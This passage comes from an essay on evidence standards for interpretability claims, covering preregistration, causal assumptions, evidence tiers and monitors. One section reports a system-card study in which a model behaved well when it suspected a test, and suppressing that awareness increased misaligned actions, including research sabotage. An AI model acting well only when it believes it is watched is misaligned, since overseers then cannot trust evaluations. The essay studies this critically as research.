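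Registering the direction of an expected effect also makes a small result slightly stronger. In one experiment, the model's preference for the rule fell steadily across four levels of editing. Four values would decrease steadily by chance one time in 24, or one time in 12 if a steady increase would also have counted as support.

Shi and colleagues are unusually open about their mistakes. They list every registered prediction with its outcome and print the failures in bold. They also describe 12 deviations from their plans and seven design errors in one registration. One error was to predict that a training method would give reliable agreement between runs, even though they expected, in the same document, that a condition for that agreement would not be met. They have published most of the frozen plans and code but are withholding ten files for now.

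One of their rules returned the verdict "genuine global loss" for a trend that had not been lost. The rule tested only whether the width of the representations caused the trend. They print the verdict and say that its wording is false. A researcher who registers a rule that ends in "v encodes sentiment" could have the same problem if the rule tests only whether v predicts star ratings.

### Stating the causal assumptions

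A registration can fix every step of a patching experiment without explaining why a successful patch would mean that the model uses v. That inference depends on identification assumptions, the economists' term for the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. One such assumption is that the patch does not activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 had a large effect but violated this assumption.

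Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four did not state them. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions.

The audit is suggestive but small. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling at random, and a single person coded them. They extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. A section in the body of a paper would rarely be visible there, so the count would probably have been at or near zero whatever the papers contained. The coders also agreed only weakly on how much each paper disclosed (a kappa of 0.26).

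Lin and Liu propose a remedy that takes little work. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. They concede that these disclosures could become boilerplate. A sentiment study can avoid this by tying each assumption to a result, for example, "If later layers recompute sentiment from the words, ablating the direction v will understate its role."

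### Reviewing that continues after publication

Registering a study in advance constrains the researchers, but it doesn't make their study comparable with others. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues later found that both papers were partly right but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. The conflict could have arisen even if both teams had registered their methods.

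Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could attach replications, negative results, criticisms and partial results to a paper at any time. Much of this material already exists in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't easily find it. The platform would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption failed, the platform would flag every claim that depends on it. The community could then turn recurring lessons into guidelines.

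Some researchers worry that standards will restrict new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and backed by evidence, and that passing a checklist should not count as proof of quality. The larger difficulty is getting people to participate. Lan and colleagues have not yet attracted users, and checking other people's work does little for a researcher's career. They hope that public reviewing records and credit for small contributions will help.

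### Objections to preregistration

A common argument for preregistration is that it lets readers see how severe a test was. Rubin (2025) replies in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* that this depends on what "severe" means. For the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. Selective reporting matters on this view because the best of 3,888 analyses is likely to pass even if v has nothing to do with sentiment. Rubin accepts that preregistration may help here.

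Karl Popper measured severity differently, as

p(e | h, b) / p(e | b),

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. Suppose the sentiment claim gives a 90% probability to a large fall in AUROC on reviews without exclamation marks, and background knowledge alone gives it 10%. The severity is then 9. If ablating almost any direction would cause such a fall, background knowledge might give it 80%, and the severity would drop to about 1.1. The date on which the researcher wrote the prediction does not enter the formula.

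Rubin is right that a timestamp cannot make an easy test hard. Someone who accepts Popper's measure should look first at the rival explanation and the comparison vectors. But a reader who suspects selective reporting also needs to know how many analyses the researcher tried, and Popper's formula doesn't include that number.

Rubin also argues that registration doesn't make a test's severity clearer, even in Mayo's sense, if researchers may depart from the plan in response to the data. Different data would have prompted different changes, so nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would give a false positive. This is a good reason to distrust changes made after seeing the test results. The argument is weaker against conditional rules written beforehand, such as a rule that voids a result if the ablation damages the model's performance on ordinary text, because the plan still determines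 what happens with any data.

A more practical problem is that researchers can run quick experiments before registering them. A clinical trial is hard to run in secret, but one of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and ablating a direction in an existing model can be quicker still. A researcher could try twenty versions and register the one that worked. As Jessica acknowledges, preregistration remains an honour system. The best protection is to test on something that does not exist at registration, such as reviews that people have yet to write or a model that nobody has trained.

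A registered test can also be almost impossible to fail, as with three of McCann's four pass marks. Shi and colleagues found this problem in their own comparison of minimum spanning trees, which link all the inputs in a dataset using the smallest total length. They had planned to attribute the overlap between two models' trees mostly to nearest neighbours if, among other conditions, at least 70% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. But such links made up 84% to 85% of every tree, so this condition was nearly certain to hold.

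They also registered nine main tests of a theorem in an artificial model that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, and all nine passed. The theorem's main prediction failed in trained image networks, which did not satisfy those assumptions. The nine passes are good evidence that the mathematics and code are correct, but not that trained networks behave as the theorem predicts. Before registering a test, a researcher should run it on null models or shuffled labels and report how often it passes.

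The last objection is that registration could discourage exploration. One of the six students realised that their earlier work identifying behaviours in transformers would have been hard to preregister because it was exploratory. The sentiment neuron was also found through exploration. Requiring registration for all such work would be a mistake. It is enough to label the work as exploratory and register the test that follows.

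### A registration for the sentiment claim

The example below uses the ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Its figures and exploratory results are all invented. A real registration would base its thresholds on the exploratory work.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 December 2026, with the analysis code frozen |
| Claim | Pythia-410M models use a sentiment direction v, built from film reviews, to judge restaurant reviews. Other directions may also carry sentiment. |
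| Already tried | 144 combinations of layer, token and method, all on film reviews in the original run |
| Recipe for v | Difference of means over 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews, at the last token in layer 12, repeated in each seed |
| Test data | 500 five-star and 500 one-star restaurant reviews posted in January 2027, without exclamation marks |
| Seeds | Five new seeds, with four more left unopened for replication. No additions after a verdict. |
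| Intervention | Set every token's score on v in layer 12 to its average on film reviews |
| Outcome | Fall in the AUROC of the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" as the next word |
| Prediction | A fall of at least 0.10 |
| Rival explanation | v tracks exclamation marks, which predicts a fall below 0.03 |
| Comparison | 19 shuffled-label vectors in each seed |
| Supported if | In every scoreable seed, the fall is at least 0.10 and larger than the fall from any comparison vector |
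| Refuted if | In at least three seeds, the 95% interval for the fall lies entirely below 0.10 |
| Undecided if | Any other result occurs |
| Unscoreable if | A seed's AUROC before ablation is below 0.85, or ablation raises the loss on ordinary text by more than 2%. With fewer than four scoreable seeds, there is no verdict. |
| Precision | The 95% interval should extend no more than about 0.035 either side of the estimate |
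| Can the test fail? | In a trial on film reviews, none of 100 shuffled-label vectors met the conditions for support |
| Causal assumptions | Removing v removes little besides sentiment. The next-word preference reflects the model's judgement. If later layers work out sentiment again, the fall understates the role of v. |
| Changes | Dated amendments only, before anyone runs the test data. Later analyses count as exploratory. |

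If the fall is 0.08 in all five seeds, with intervals from 0.05 to 0.11, the verdict is "undecided". The result still counts against the exclamation mark explanation, which predicted a fall below 0.03. If the fall is 0.04, with intervals from 0.01 to 0.07, the result refutes the claim as written. The researcher could then register a new claim that v has a smaller effect and test it on the four unopened seeds with new reviews.

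## Deciding how much evidence a claim needs

A preregistration needs a pass mark, which should depend on what the researcher claims and what people will do if they believe it. "Sentiment is readable from layer 12 of this model" needs far less evidence than "language models have a sentiment direction". The same claim needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

Suppose that acting on a claim gains B if the claim is true and loses C if it is false. If the probability that it is true is p, acting is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)C, or

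p > C / (B + C).

How much evidence a claim needs depends on how the claim will be used, as an example with invented figures shows. A researcher deciding whether to spend a week studying a proposed sentiment direction v might gain about as much if the label is right as they would lose if it is wrong, so they need the label to be more than 50% likely to be right. A shop that wants to use v to choose which angry customers reach a human might lose 19 times as much from a wrong label as it gains from a right one, so it needs a probability above 95%. If only one proposed direction in ten has the right label, the odds start at 1 to 9. The researcher then needs evidence that is more than 9 times as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong, and the shop needs evidence that is more than 171 times as likely.

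### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. The paper's main example is refusal, and the table applies the same reasoning to v.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
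|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do scores on v predict whether a review is positive? | Sentiment is readable from this layer | The model uses v |
| Intervention | Does changing the score change the model's answers on average? | Changing v affects answers under the tested conditions | v is the only mechanism, or works on new topics |
| Counterfactual | The model misjudged this review. Would a different score have led to the right answer? | The change would have worked in this run | It would work on other reviews |

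Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations. If the positive reviews in a dataset are all of comedies and the negative ones all of horror films, v may track sentiment or genre, and adding more reviews of the same kind won't show which. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. How small the class must be depends on the task. Sorting reviews only requires a representation that keeps the positive and negative ones linearly separable. Steering requires knowing which group of dimensions carries the concept, and editing a single fact requires identifying individual elements.

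The counterfactual level is easier to reach in neural networks than in medicine, where a doctor can't give one patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. A researcher can run a model twice on the same review, with the same random draws, and change the score on v in only one run. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed. Tanyel and Ayvaz, for example, found that much of one large patching effect disappeared when they held the model's later attention patterns constant.

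The hierarchy also doesn't distinguish claims by how general they are. "Ablating v changes this model's answers" and "ablating such a direction changes any language model's answers" are both claims about interventions, but the second needs far more evidence. Joshi and colleagues treat generality as a separate question, which causal inference researchers call transportability.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how well researchers match their wording to their evidence. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. However, they judged a claim's strength partly by its verb and often treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while many people who write "encodes" mean only that a probe can read the concept. They acknowledge this and call the mismatches potential gaps, so the result is better evidence that the vocabulary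 is ambiguous than that the findings are false.

### Verdict tiers

The website Mechanistic Validity uses similar ideas to grade claims about circuits. Its pages name no author or institution, so the grades have only as much authority as the arguments behind them. The table summarises the five tiers in its *Verdicts*. Each tier also requires everything in the tiers before it.

| Tier | Main evidence it adds |
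|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined concept, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | An ablation that changes the behaviour more than ablating random components of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The component can produce the behaviour with little help, and ablating it affects unrelated behaviours much less |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on two new sets of prompts or in two model sizes |
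| Validated | A complete account within a stated scope, including a new numerical prediction that came true |

Two other verdicts fall outside this order. "Underdetermined" means the evidence fits rival explanations about equally well, as when a vector might track either sentiment or exclamation marks. "Disconfirmed" means a prediction failed or the result came from a flaw in the measurement. The weakest type of evidence determines the grade, so a strong steering result can't make up for an unreliable measurement.

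That rule is sensible, but the site applies its scheme inconsistently. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* places Triangulated below Mechanistically supported and states that no published interpretability paper has reached Validated, but *Verdict Tier 5* grades a published account of how a small transformer does modular addition as Validated. Anyone who quotes a tier should therefore also list the evidence behind it.

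A single ladder of evidence also suits some uses badly. In Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing, a probe stays at Proposed until someone intervenes on the model, however accurate the probe is. That rule is right for a claim about how the model works, but the shop could use a probe to flag angry messages even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe detects. More ablations would raise the probe's grade without making it better at flagging those messages.

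### What to ask for

In the table below, P marks an entry based on a published proposal and J marks the author's own judgement.

| | Readable signal in one model | Monitor for one deployed model | Causal role in one model | General fact about language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | New examples and one new source (J) | Real traffic in its usual proportions, near-misses and attempts at evasion (J) | Paraphrased prompts (P) and one new topic (J) | New conditions (P), including whole topics and formats (J) |
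| Controls | Random networks and control labels (P) | A classifier that reads only the text (J) | Random components of equal size and unrelated tasks (P); vectors for rival concepts (J) | The causal-role controls in every model (J) |
| Interventions | None (P) | None, unless someone will also steer with it (J) | Tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity (P), at ordinary strengths (J) | The same tests in every model (J), with a registered prediction (P) |
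| Seeds | One for the model, three for any SAE (J) | One for the model, three for any SAE (J) | One for the model, three for any SAE (J) | Several (P), with at least five in one family (J) |
| Checkpoints | The one in the claim (J) | Every version in use (J) | The one in the claim (J) | Several (P), from early to late in training (J) |
| Families | One (J) | One (J) | One (J) | Models not used to form the claim (P), from at least three families (J) |

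The controls for a readable signal come from Hewitt and Liang and from Méloux and colleagues. The table requires no interventions for that claim, following Joshi and colleagues' hierarchy. Barez and colleagues propose checking paraphrases, seeds and checkpoints, and testing necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Mechanistic Validity is the source for the random components of equal size, and the registered prediction, new conditions and held-out models come from Bugaud. These proposals mostly specify kinds of evidence, so nearly all the amounts in the table are judgements.

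Barez and colleagues include agreement across seeds in the evaluation of any finding. The table requires it only for general claims, because a second model that lacks v can't refute a claim about the first. A claim based on an SAE feature needs several SAE seeds even if it concerns only one model, because the feature may otherwise be an artifact of one dictionary. If all five model seeds tested show the effect, the lower bound on the share of runs with the effect is 55%. Success in three model families gives no such bound, because the families aren't a random sample.

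A unit can have a causal role without being necessary or sufficient, so the wording of a causal claim should depend on the results of the three tests. If ablation lowers accuracy by 5 points, that justifies "contributes to" but not "is responsible for".

Monitors need to be tested on real traffic because the proportion of positive cases affects how many of their alarms are correct. Suppose the shop's monitor catches 90% of angry messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a test set of 500 angry and 500 ordinary messages, 95% of its alarms are correct (450 of 475). If only one message in a hundred is angry, the same probe produces 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 messages. Only 15% of its alarms are then correct, and staff may soon stop reading them.

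The label "song titles" fits the sentences that most activate BERT neuron 221 among Quora questions, but not among question-answering passages or novels, so the neuron is not a readable signal for song titles. A claim limited to Quora questions would still need measurements of precision and recall and a comparison with random directions.

The evidence is almost enough to call the sentiment neuron a readable signal for reviews, since a single cut-off sorts film reviews well, but a comparison with random networks is still needed. Samples generated with the neuron set to extreme values partly support the claim that it plays a causal role in that model. Two retrained models of the same kind are too few to establish a general fact about language models.

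### One large model that nobody can retrain

A company that wants to know what its own very large model will do needs strong evidence about that model, but it doesn't need a claim about other training runs. It usually can't train four more models to see whether a direction reappears, but it can repeat almost every step except the training.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), for example, examines whether some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on internal representations of being tested. In tests that tempted it to misbehave, the model behaved well, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might carry this information. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between activations on pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and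 "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted each vector at every token.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

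On the first test, subtracting any of the vectors made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers used ten random SAE features scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. These had smaller effects on how often the model mentioned tests, and they produced no misaligned actions. The researchers also excluded garbled responses, repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot of the model, and tried longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

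They also looked for signs that four of the SAE features play a part in normal behaviour. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, the features' ordinary activations predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance, when the model had not mentioned a test.

Ten random vectors are too few to judge a single chosen vector at the 5% level. The pattern across all the vectors is stronger evidence. If, say, seven of the 14 chosen vectors and none of the random ones caused misaligned actions, the probability of all seven being in the chosen group by chance would be about 1%. That figure is somewhat too low, since several of the chosen vectors concern fiction and may overlap. The four prompt-based vectors also varied in length, so the random features were not a matched control for them. Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths by hand to get large effects without serious damage.

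The evidence for the label is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors mixed awareness of tests with good behaviour itself. Some of the vectors may instead represent suspicion in general. A less suspicious model would mention tests less often and follow harmful instructions more readily, which is the kind of misbehaviour that increased in the longer conversations. Anthropic could check this without retraining by subtracting the same vectors while the model looks for phishing emails. If the model then misses more phishing emails, "suspicion" is the better label.

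For other replications, the company could use a hundred random vectors instead of ten, train new SAEs on the same activations, reword the paired prompts, and write new temptations after fixing the steering strengths. It could also repeat the search in its other models. These replications would test the claim about the deployed model, though they would not show what another training run would produce.

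Outsiders have fewer options because they don't have the weights. Limited access also affects ordinary benchmarks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports as a main finding that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on internal testing frameworks.

Outsiders can try the method on other models. According to the news site gentic.news, the UK AI Security Institute repeated the steering method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, and the results cast doubt on using unrelated vectors as a neutral control. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Because the researchers know the intended difference, they can check whether steering recovers the behaviour the models show outside tests. Success would be evidence for the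 method, but not for any particular vector in Claude.

Claims also tend to become stronger as other people repeat them. Anthropic tried subtracting 14 vectors, and the highest misalignment rate with any of them was 8% to 9%, on one set of prompts. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes this as researchers subtracting "the evaluation-awareness vector" to get a "more realistic" rate of 8%. The experiment doesn't show that the model would misbehave 8% of the time if it believed the situations were real.

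### Does the label matter if the method works?

Some researchers would give labels less weight. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks where success would be progress towards the final goal. On this view, a company that wants to catch angry messages should test whether its monitor catches them, and asking whether v "really" encodes anger is a distraction. This approach has a good record of exposing methods that score well on internal measures but have no practical use.

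Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a test with a magnet can show that one is magnetised. For example, they cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on SAE features failed when the data changed.

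Suppose the shop's "anger" direction actually tracks exclamation marks and capital letters. The monitor works well in live chat, but when the shop connects it to email, it misses furious customers who write in careful paragraphs. The shop couldn't have predicted this failure from the monitor's performance in chat, but could have if it had known the right label for the direction.

But a correct label doesn't guarantee performance either. Anger may be harder to detect in emails, or the cut-off may need to change. The theorems that Joshi and colleagues rely on also require certain conditions, such as data in which concepts vary separately, and researchers have to check whether real text meets them. So both sides need tests under new conditions, and a label is useful largely because it helps researchers choose which conditions to test.

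How much the label matters depends on how quickly people would discover a failure. If staff at the shop read a sample of unflagged messages every day, they will notice the problem with email within a week, so good performance is enough evidence. A company using a deception monitor gets no such feedback, because nobody knows about the cases the monitor misses. The company has to predict where the monitor will fail, so it should test rival labels before relying on the monitor.

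### Checklists and false assurance

A table of requirements makes gaps easier to see, but people can satisfy it without learning much. For example, a single random vector meets a requirement for a random control, and two collections of film reviews meet a requirement for two datasets. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's nine considerations for judging causes influenced the tiers in Mechanistic Validity, which points out that Hill did not intend his considerations as a checklist.

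In Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim*, a paper passes the check on alternative explanations if it either addresses them or acknowledges that they are unresolved. A paper could therefore pass by listing every rival label without testing any. The procedure also accepts criteria that a paper has only partly met, whereas the site's tier rules require it to meet them fully.

Automated review can add to the problem if it looks only at the write-up. Lan and colleagues describe a checklist tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation gives evidence for its claims. This can catch a missing control, but not one that the researchers reported but ran incorrectly. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes also checking the paper's code and data and repeating the work. Its system, MechEvalAgent, evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research produced by people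 and AI agents.

Repeating the work is a much better check on the numbers, but it can fail to catch a wrong label. For example, rerunning the BERT study on Quora questions alone would not show that neuron 221's label is wrong.
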